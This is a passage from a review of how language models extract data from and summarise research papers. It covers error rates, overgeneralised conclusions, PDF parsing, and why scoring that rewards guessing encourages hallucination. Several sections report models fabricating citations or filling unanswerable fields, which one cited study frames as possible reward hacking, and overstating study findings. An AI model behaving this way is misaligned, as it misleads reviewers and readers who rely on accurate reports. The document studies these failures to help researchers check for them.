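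The number is in the paper and the unit is correct, so a test that scores only the constant will mark it right. But in the row, calcium binds two and a half times more weakly at low magnesium than the scientists found. The 2006 review collected such constants for a computer model of the heartbeat, where an error like this would change how strongly the simulated muscle responds to calcium.

People make this mistake too. Romanov and colleagues rechecked the papers when almost all the models disagreed with the reference standard. They found errors in their own data, including magnesium concentrations that belonged to other measurements.

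The same problem appears in agriculture. In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied intercropping, in which farmers grow two crops together. Its usual measure, the land equivalent ratio, divides each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone and adds the two results. If wheat yields 3 tonnes per hectare in the mixture and 5 alone, and beans yield 1.2 and 2, the ratio is 3/5 + 1.2/2 = 1.2, so growing the crops separately would take 20% more land for the same harvest.

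All four yields have to come from comparable plots. If the model takes the wheat yield from an unfertilised plot that produced only 4 tonnes, the ratio becomes 1.35 and the benefit of intercropping looks almost twice as large, even though every number in the calculation appears in the paper.

Lu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 90 intercropping papers with 42 fields per record. The best average score was 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness with completeness. Some runs failed altogether, and one model produced no output file for 42 of the 90 papers. They then used the extracted data to repeat a published analysis of whether intercropping works better when the two crops' growing seasons overlap less. Most versions of the data gave the right direction for the relationship but not an accurate estimate of its size. Such data might be acceptable for a review that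 needs only the direction, but most meta-analyses aim to estimate the size.

### Which errors are most common

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, give the best breakdown for newer models. They ran GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from reviews about oral cancer, gum disease, antibiotics and ibuprofen. In 52 of the studies, they classified all 1,003 disagreements between the models and the reference standard. A language model proposed the labels, and an expert in systematic reviews checked every one.

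Only 298 of the disagreements, or 30%, were clearly model errors. In another 27%, the reference standard was wrong, blank or incorrectly marked "not reported". In a further 24%, the human reviewers had taken a step that the paper doesn't spell out, such as reading a value off a graph. The rest were mostly ambiguous fields or differences in wording. If these proportions are typical, many published error rates overstate how often newer models are wrong. But the researchers deliberately chose low-scoring fields for most of the sample, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

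| Model error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing row | 75 | A later time point that the paper reports only in the text |
| Stated value marked "not reported" | 63 | An event count in a crowded results table |
| Wrong group, table or time point | 60 | A result from a similar-looking table |
| Wrong set of participants or neighbouring column | 49 | Everyone in the trial instead of one group |
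| Wrong denominator or part of the paper | 37 | The number of lesions instead of the number of patients |
| Mixed-up treatments | 14 | The drug's dosing schedule entered for the placebo group |

The first two rows add up to 138 omissions, and the other four to 160 context errors, most of which are misattributions. The list has no class for fabricated values. Among the sepsis models of 2024, omissions far outnumbered other errors for outcomes. Here omissions and context errors were about equally common, which fits Romanov and colleagues' finding that newer models locate most of the numbers but don't always match them to the right experiment.

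Other tests of recent models also found few fabrications. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on papers about microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, though a true rate of up to about 4% could produce that result by chance. Both models did omit information. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most of the four, while the smaller and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted the least.

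A model that rarely makes anything up can still make many errors when extracting data from a dense table. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes an attempt to extract the subgroup results of the IPSOS cancer trial with a single prompt. Of 12 rows, 8 contained at least one error, and 2 rows were missing. The researchers chose this one table to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often extraction goes this badly.

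### How much the instructions help

Telling the model which value to extract helps when the main difficulty is choosing between similar ones. Kosuri and colleagues compared bare field descriptions with fuller ones that added hints, rules and examples. One rule tells the model to return the number of people analysed, not the number enrolled. The fuller descriptions did better in 40 of 51 comparisons, but the median gain was only 0.014 in F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

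One form, which asked for details of diagnostic tests for oral cancer, was an exception. Without the hints, rules and examples, Claude's score on it fell from 0.724 to 0.247, and the other two models' scores fell about as far. Switching models never changed the overall score for a set of papers by more than about 0.05. A team with limited time would therefore do better to improve the definitions of its confusing fields than to compare models. The gains may be smaller in a new review, because the researchers refined their definitions on papers from the same sets they used for scoring.

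Romanov and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the expert's prompt with prompts the models had written for themselves. On eight papers, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 32.5 percentage points. Across the models, accuracy fell most for the measurement method, by an average of 27.5 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the binding constants hardly changed. A strong model can find a constant without much guidance, but it needs an expert to explain how to tell the methods apart.

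It is less clear whether splitting the work into more steps helps. For the IPSOS table, a system that proposed values and then corrected them against the PDF got every row right with the same model. But in the intercropping study, a single direct prompt beat both a two-step workflow and a team of agents. Kosuri and colleagues found that replacing their multi-step system with one prompt changed the overall score by at most 0.036, and sometimes improved it. Extra steps seem most likely to help with large tables, where a single answer can leave out rows, but on other tasks they give errors more chances to build up.

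### Typical failures by type of item

The errors that are easiest to notice are not always the ones that do the most damage.

| Type of item | Typical failure | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year, country | Few errors with a capable model | The value conflicts with the paper's first page |
| Sample size | The number enrolled instead of the number analysed | Percentages calculated from it don't match those in the paper |
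| Event counts and other outcomes | "Not reported", or a value from another group or time point | The results table has a value for the blank field, or has the returned number under a different heading |
| Subgroups and later time points | A whole row is missing | The output has fewer rows than the paper, but no visible gap |
| Experimental conditions | A correct number with the wrong preparation, dose or method | The number is in the paper, and only the methods section or a table heading reveals the error |
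| Numbers from scanned papers | A garbled exponent or decimal point | The value is far outside the range of other studies |
| Fields with several labels | Some labels are missing and others are wrong | Two extractors, or two runs, give different lists |
| Importance or relevance | Too many papers count as important | The list is much longer than an expert would expect |
| Findings and limitations in free text | Most of the evidence is missing | Everything in the output is correct, so only reading the paper reveals the gap |
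| Fields the paper doesn't answer | A value where the field should be blank | No passage in the paper supports the value |

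## Summaries that claim more than the study found

A model can extract every number correctly and still summarize the results badly. Even a summary with no made-up facts can mislead if it leaves out the conditions that limited the result. Suppose the conclusion of the invented heart failure trial was: "Among people over 70 with heart failure, 10 mg of the drug a day reduced hospital admissions over six months compared with placebo."

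| Change | Rewritten conclusion | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Population dropped | "In heart failure, 10 mg of the drug a day reduced hospital admissions over six months compared with placebo." | The drug also works at 50 |
| Dose dropped | "Among people over 70 with heart failure, the drug reduced hospital admissions over six months compared with placebo." | Any dose works |
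| Past result turned into a general claim | "The drug reduces hospital admissions in people over 70 with heart failure." | The effect holds for all such people, for as long as they take the drug |
| Finding turned into a recommendation | "Doctors should prescribe the drug to people over 70 with heart failure." | Someone has weighed the benefit against the harms and the cost |

The general claim would mislead a reader badly in this case, because most of the drug's advantage had gone after twelve months.

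*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Peters and Chin-Yee, gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's conclusion was that 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Its summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

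### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest tested in March 2025. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from leading medical journals or from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

Two researchers marked a text as broad if its account of the results contained a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. A generic is a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "75%", for example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The researchers marked the original texts in the same way, so they measured whether a summary was broader than the original, not whether the broader claim was true.

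By this definition, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were already broad. The table gives the share of broad summaries for the models that received all three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to "take a deep breath" and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
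|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% (DeepSeek with the simple prompt) to 73% (LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt) of cases, after subtracting the abstracts' own rate of 20%. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o narrowed three and broadened 48.

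Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that request than with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token.

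Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. With the simple prompt, the share of LLaMA's summaries that were broad rose from 51% in version 2 to 89% in version 3.3, though GPT-4.5, at 41%, did better than ChatGPT-4o. The paper recommends Claude because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. This support is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, when only 20 of the abstracts were broad themselves. GPT-4.5, which the paper classes as overgeneralising, produced 41.

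Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not frequencies. If 40% of the expert summaries had been broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries were broad, which is less than twice as many. The comparison also left out Claude, and press officers might have written broader summaries than these experts did.

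Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a reviewer would get today. In an informal check described in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same shifts.

### Whether a broad summary is a wrong one

Grawitch mainly objects that much of what the study counts as overgeneralisation is ordinary scientific writing. An abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, and the discussion section usually goes much further. People often read a summary to learn what a result means, which takes some generalising. When DeepSeek summarised a study linking weight-loss surgery to a lower incidence of cancer, for example, it changed "was associated with" to "is associated with". That counts as an overgeneralisation,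 but it would mislead few readers.

Peters and Chin-Yee's counts imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals already contained broad claims, so scientists often write this way themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that broad claims are sometimes justified, and they use the original text only as a baseline.

But the same label covers more serious changes. One abstract concluded that an operation on the deep veins of the leg was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully in patients with no other surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called the operation "safe and effective" and credited it with "significant benefits" in saving limbs. Because the count treats this like a change of tense, it can't show how often summaries do harm. Utrecht University's publicity for the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, also blurred the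 distinction. It reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study did not judge accuracy and the 73% came from one model with one prompt.

Broad phrasing is harmless if readers supply the missing limits. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers do this. The study presented 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, and ran 50 chats each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

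Laypeople rated generics 0.32 points higher than psychologists did and 0.48 points higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. Graduates from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, though there were only 39 of these graduates. The experts' caution seems to come from knowing the field, so reviewers working outside their speciality may read generics much as laypeople do.

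The researchers also asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its chats, sometimes on the grounds that hedging dilutes the message, while DeepSeek chose it in only 4%.

These differences are modest, and a rating of a single sentence doesn't show how a model would summarise a paper. Some of the conclusions, such as the one about statins, are also well established, so a high rating may be correct. Still, the results weaken Grawitch's objection when the readers are not specialists. They also cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier proposal to make models summarise in the past tense, because laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as only somewhat narrower than generics.

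How closely a summary must keep to a study's findings depends on who will use it and for what. A newspaper reader may need a plain statement of what a body of research shows. A review team needs to know what each study found, because it generalises later, from all the studies together. If the summaries leave out the age group and the dose, the team can't see that two trials tested different things.

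### Conflicting and faulty studies

A summary of several studies can go wrong in more ways, because the model also has to decide how much weight to give each study. Suppose three small, poorly run trials found that the heart failure drug worked and one large, careful trial found that it did not. "Most studies show a benefit" would be true, but a good review might conclude that the drug does not work.

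Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about the results. The possible answers were that the treatment increased an outcome, reduced it or made no difference, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the review 62.4% of the time. The models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, often choosing a more definite answer.

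DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every individual study pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Reviewers can reach an answer that no single study supports, for instance if they distrust the studies or if pooling small trials reveals an effect that each was too small to detect. Asking the models to grade the quality of the evidence did not solve the problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which often had only abstracts to work from, while the reviewers had whole papers.

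Models can also draw false conclusions from false evidence. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses and found that every model worked factually incorrect evidence into coherent but false conclusions instead of rejecting it. The source supports these conclusions, so they aren't hallucinations even in the broad sense. A model that writes a summary directly from the papers may skip the quality assessment that would expose a faulty study.

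The same thing happened with real papers when Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools to synthesize the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. Several of the articles describe the plume as warm and moist, but the scientists who first described it meant warm, dry air above a moist layer. One synthesis repeated the mistake, and a search of the cited papers would have found support for it.

Two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which, and found them largely accurate but short on insight. They disagreed about the overall quality of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, giving it average scores of 4.3 and 2.8 out of 5. But they agreed that the syntheses from all three tools described agreement in the literature too confidently. One synthesis by Google's NotebookLM described "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden mentioning consensus that the sources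 did not demonstrate.

Other recent comparisons also suggest that models are weak at synthesis. Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, tested models on screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, and found that performance fell most in interpretive analysis and in combining sources. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models to meta-analyze five trials on each of two treatments. The models wrote plausible medical prose, but their methods were inconsistent and some of their numbers were wrong. The test was small, with only one attempt per model for each treatment.

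However, Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* in which experts preferred literature summaries by OpenScholar, a model built for this task, to those by PhD students and postdocs. This suggests that a specialised tool can write a useful overview, but it doesn't show that each conclusion preserves the limits of the underlying studies, since a reader can prefer a summary without checking that.

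### Uncertainty that disappears in the wording

Cochrane reviews rate the certainty of their evidence with the GRADE system, which has four levels from high to very low. Each level has its own wording, so a reader can tell from the verb how much to trust the result. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested whether models keep that wording. Four open-weight research agents each answered 65 questions three times. The questions came from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and the agents could search for the review and read its abstract.

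| Certainty of the evidence | Expected wording | Answers with mismatched wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | "The drug reduces admissions" | 10% |
| Moderate | "The drug probably reduces admissions" | 29% |
| Low | "The drug may reduce admissions" | 48% |
| Very low | "The evidence is very uncertain" | 5% |

The agents rarely got the direction of an effect wrong (3% to 7% of the time, depending on the agent). In 92% of the cases with mismatched wording, the answer gave an acceptable certainty level but described the effect in words that did not fit it. For example, an answer might rate the evidence as low-certainty but state flatly that a treatment makes no difference, so someone who reads only the first sentence would miss the uncertainty.

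Most of the mismatched answers were too strong. Even agents that had read the review overstated the effect in 114 of 639 answers (18%). When Gumus hid the reviews and made the agents work from earlier evidence, many of the failed answers instead rated the certainty too low.

The 18% may be too high. Nearly half of the overstatements in the study were plain claims of little or no difference, and Gumus leaves open whether those should count as errors. Language models graded the answers, and physicians have not yet checked the grading. The study tested no commercial models. It is still some of the best recent evidence on this problem, because the reviews are so new and the study separates the wording of an answer from its content.

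### What a reader can check

A reader can catch most of these errors by comparing the summary with the paper on five points. The summary "The drug keeps people with heart failure out of hospital", a made-up example, fails on all five.

- **Population:** The trial included only people over 70. The dose and the length of follow-up also limit the result, and the summary gives neither.
- **Comparison:** The drug did better than a placebo. That doesn't show that it does better than the drugs patients already take.
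- **Size of effect:** Over six months, 10% of people on the drug went into hospital, compared with 25% on placebo, or 15 fewer per 100. A summary that says only "60% lower risk" is correct but incomplete. In a group where just 2% would go into hospital anyway, the same relative reduction would spare about one person in 100.
- **Certainty:** The risk ratio is 0.40, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with a much smaller benefit. For a summary of several studies, the reader should compare its verbs with the review's certainty rating.
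- **Tense:** "Keeps" turns what happened in one trial into a general rule. "Should" would turn it into advice, which needs evidence on harms and costs as well.

A team can also put these points into the prompt. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to keep the source paper's hedges, preserve the precision of numbers and confidence intervals, and not change "may be associated with" to "causes". Such rules are more specific than a request to avoid inaccuracies, so they may work better. But the tool that claimed "absolute consensus" did so despite a specific rule against it, and it took an expert reader to notice the error.

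## Why models state things a paper does not say

An instruction to the model can't prevent an error that arose before the model read the paper, such as the loss of a table's headings when software converted the PDF. A reviewer has to find out where an error came from to keep it from recurring.

In the invented heart failure trial, 12 people on the drug were hospitalized within six months and 34 within twelve. Suppose a tool returns 34 as the six-month count. The conversion may have dropped the headings that separate the two time points. The model may have received the headings but read the wrong column. It may have learned that number in training, from an earlier report of the trial. Or it may never have received the six-month table and filled the empty field with the only count it had. The output is the same in all four cases, but better instructions would help in only some of them.

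### Damage to the document

Copying a table out of a PDF keeps the values but loses almost all of the structure, as *LIFT* (2026) describes. If the heart failure table becomes "12 30 34 41", the model has to guess which number belongs to which group and time point.

Problems with reading PDFs can by themselves make a tool much less accurate. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-4 extracted data from the same ten articles. Claude 2 got 96.3% of the items right. GPT-4, which needed a third-party plug-in to read PDFs, got 68.8%, and most of its errors came from the plug-in. When given selected text from the papers instead, GPT-4 got every item right.

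Many newer models can read a page as an image, which preserves its layout. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) compared programs on 451 tables, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 models beat the specialised software. The Gemini models still misaligned merged cells, altered some values and matched others to the wrong headings. A table corrupted in this way can be worse than a missing one, because it looks complete. Weaker models had much more trouble with complex tables. On a ten-point scale, GLM-4.5V scored 2.19 points lower on complex tables than on simple ones, while Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher on the complex ones. Specialised software worked well in *CLEAR* (2026), where a dedicated table reader failed on only one table in 30 and a small general model merged or split cells.

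Text from scanned papers contains misread characters, such as the garbled exponents in the calcium papers. Graphs in old papers are often even harder to read. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) describes low-resolution scans with cut-off axes and unreadable scales. If a result appears only in such a graph, no model can recover the exact value. Conversion to plain text usually drops the graph and keeps only the caption.

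Romanov and colleagues point out that chatbots used in a browser can process documents and select passages without showing the user, so the model may not receive the whole paper. Reviewers who use these products may not be able to tell whether this happened.

### Finding the right number in a long text

Long prompts can cause errors. Romanov and colleagues cite experiments showing that models did worse with longer prompts and that the position of the key information affected the result. They also cite an experiment in which long, detailed prompts improved performance on financial tasks. These findings may be compatible, since detailed instructions help a model but pages of irrelevant text don't. For a single paper, length is probably no longer the main problem with leading models, since the best three in Romanov and colleagues' own test averaged 92.6% when working from whole papers.

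Similar numbers in a table can still cause errors. If a form asks only for "admissions on the drug", both 12 and 34 fit the description, so a model can return the wrong one even when it reads the table correctly.

Unusual terminology makes it harder to match a field to the text. The calcium papers from the 1980s used different terms from today's. Romanov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, which follows instructions very faithfully, had trouble when the prompt did not allow for the old terms. That may help explain why it got nothing right on one of the 1987 papers. Following instructions well is usually an advantage, though, and was part of the reason DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V3.2.

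### When memory competes with the paper

A paper may contradict what the model learned in training, and experiments differ on which one the model follows. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages, and their models still gave the answer from training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a different answer, and their models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares several such experiments, attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence in the passages.

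GPT-5.2 sometimes relied too heavily on the text. On tasks that required its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible text contradicted that knowledge. In data extraction, however, reviewers want the model to follow the text. A published paper is also long and coherent, more like Xie's passages than a sentence with one name replaced. Direct conflicts with memory therefore probably cause few extraction errors in strong models. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) summarises research showing that models often ignore text that conflicts with their training. The small models in *Cited but Unused* did this even while citing the passage they ignored.

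Memory can also cause errors when the model can state every relevant fact correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The model may pick Einstein because so much of its training text links him to relativity. Across 2,925 questions about similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

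In a second test, on everyday choices, Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. One example question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. But papers contain similar traps. For example, a trial may exclude people with diabetes when nearly every other trial in its field includes them.

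When a paper does not report a value, a model can fill it in from what it learned in training. In the 2024 test of Claude 2 and GPT-4, both models gave correct information for items that the articles did not report explicitly. The models may have inferred this information from the text, but the researchers could not rule out that the articles were in the training data. A recalled value may be correct but have no support in the paper, in which case a reviewer can't trace it.

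### An empty field invites a value

An empty field in a form suggests that an answer exists. In the insomnia trials, GPT-4o filled in nearly all the unanswerable fields when the software repeatedly prompted it for them.

Models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked to classify 200 invented microbes. Although the prompt allowed "NA" for an unknown species, 33.6% of the answers put the species in a category. The rate was 92% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 0.5% for GPT-5 nano. The full-size GPT-5 correctly refused 97.5% of the time, slightly less often than nano, so size alone does not explain the difference. Recognising an invented species is probably easier than recognising that a real trial never reported a particular outcome, because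 the trial's paper contains many other results that could be mistaken for the missing one.

### How learning to predict text leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known explanation of why models guess. Kalai and colleagues first show that a model will make errors after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, even if its training text contains no errors.

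A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

The proof links writing true statements to recognising them through a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a very low threshold. If it accepts no false statements but rejects 30% of the true ones, its error rate on the test is 15%, because only half of the statements are true.

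Pretraining also pushes the model to match the frequencies in its training text, so about 30% of the statements it writes will be ones it would reject. Nearly all of these will be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The model's error rate when writing is therefore about 30%, twice its error rate on the test. Under the general theorem, the writing error rate is always at least twice the test error rate, apart from small corrections.

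The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. This share gives a minimum error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model may not reliably remember the results of a little-known trial. But it doesn't have to remember them when the paper is in its input, so faulty memory explains invented references and made-up details that the paper leaves out better than it explains misread tables.

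### How scoring rewards guessing

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach this reliably because most tests give no credit for it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

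If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

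*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature*, gives an example in which two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns show points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
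| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

Although o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to always answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% versus 20.2%.

Tests of data extraction can also reward guessing. A blank and a wrong value lower recall equally, so a tool tuned only for recall scores best by filling every field. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a different score for systems that answer questions from documents. It deducts four points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 80% likely to be right. The systems aren't told this rule, so the test measures how readily they abstain in normal use.

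### Objections and recent tests

The account is weakest where it links scoring to behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly, by influencing which models and methods developers choose. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which developers also use a test for training. When they train a model on school maths problems and reward only correct numbers, the model gets no reward for abstaining. It learns to produce a number, and this habit can spread to tasks where it should decline to answer.

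*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models that had only been pretrained with later versions of the same models. Across 900 questions, the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with further training. Asking for citations, which resembles adding an empty field, raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in most of the early ones. The effect was 41.5 to 47.8 percentage points larger in the later versions, depending on how many models the analysis included. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the increase was not concentrated where fabrication should have been most tempting. The later versions may just have been better at doing what the prompt asked. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle it.

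The *Nature* version shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.43 to 0.52. They also propose stating the penalty in the prompt. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, each would still have scored higher by never answering.

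Smaller models hardly respond to a stated confidence threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models and told them how confident they had to be before answering. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one point. One model abstained on 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, although it got 32% of those right when it had to answer. For extraction, this suggests that offering "not reported" as an answer matters far more than demanding 90% confidence, but that offering it can replace fabrications with omissions.

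*I-CALM* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-5 mini. With a penalty of 100 points for an error and 0.4 points for abstaining, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. But about 42% of its answers were wrong, almost the same share as with a one-point penalty.

The theory also does not easily explain why models often invent references, since most publications appear in many places and few references should be facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be true, but it puts these errors under "poor model", a category broad enough to cover almost any error after the fact, including the ones Hu and colleagues found.

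### Tracing and fixing an error

A team that finds a wrong value should first check the converted text, if the tool shows it, because changing the prompt can't restore a heading that was lost in conversion. If the text is intact, the team can give the model only the relevant table. A correct answer then suggests that the model had trouble finding the value in the full paper. To test whether the model is relying on memory, the team can change the value in a copy of the paper and run the tool again. If the tool still returns the original value, that value probably came from the model's training data.

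| Cause | Remedy | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Table without its structure | Supply the page as an image, or paste in the table with its headings | Large improvement, but merged cells still cause errors |
| Misread scan | Check key numbers, especially exponents, against the page | Unclear; scans still caused errors in the 2026 calcium test |
| Result only in a graph | Measure it with graph-reading software or ask the study's authors | Little help if the axis is unreadable |
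| Long input | Supply only the relevant sections | Probably a minor problem now for single papers |
| Several similar numbers | Define the group, time point and people analysed | Some improvement, but context errors remain common |
| Old terminology | List the older terms in the prompt | Mixed; a model that follows instructions closely may still need the list |
| Memory | Tell the model to use only the paper, and test it on an altered copy | Unclear; results vary widely by model and test |
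| Empty field | Allow "not reported", and include unanswerable fields in any test | Large improvement in some models, but even leading ones still guess too often |

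## Why a model's answer is hard to explain

Knowing that models lose table headings or fill in empty fields helps a team prevent errors, but it doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Suppose a trial's results table lists 14 deaths in the drug group within 30 days and 41 within a year. The review needs the 30-day count, and the model correctly returns 14. The reviewer has 50 more papers to process, many with similar tables, and would like to know why the model chose 14 and not 41. If it matched the time point to the column heading, it will probably get the next paper right too, but if it took the first number in the row, it will fail whenever a paper lists the one-year deaths first.

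The reviewer can ask the model for a quotation or an explanation of its answer. In principle, a specialist could also trace the computation inside the network, but this is still a research technique.

### A quotation

Suppose the tool returns the answer 14 with a quotation from the paper's results: "14 of 120 patients (11.7%) died within 30 days". The quotation shows that the paper supports the answer, and the reviewer can confirm this in seconds.

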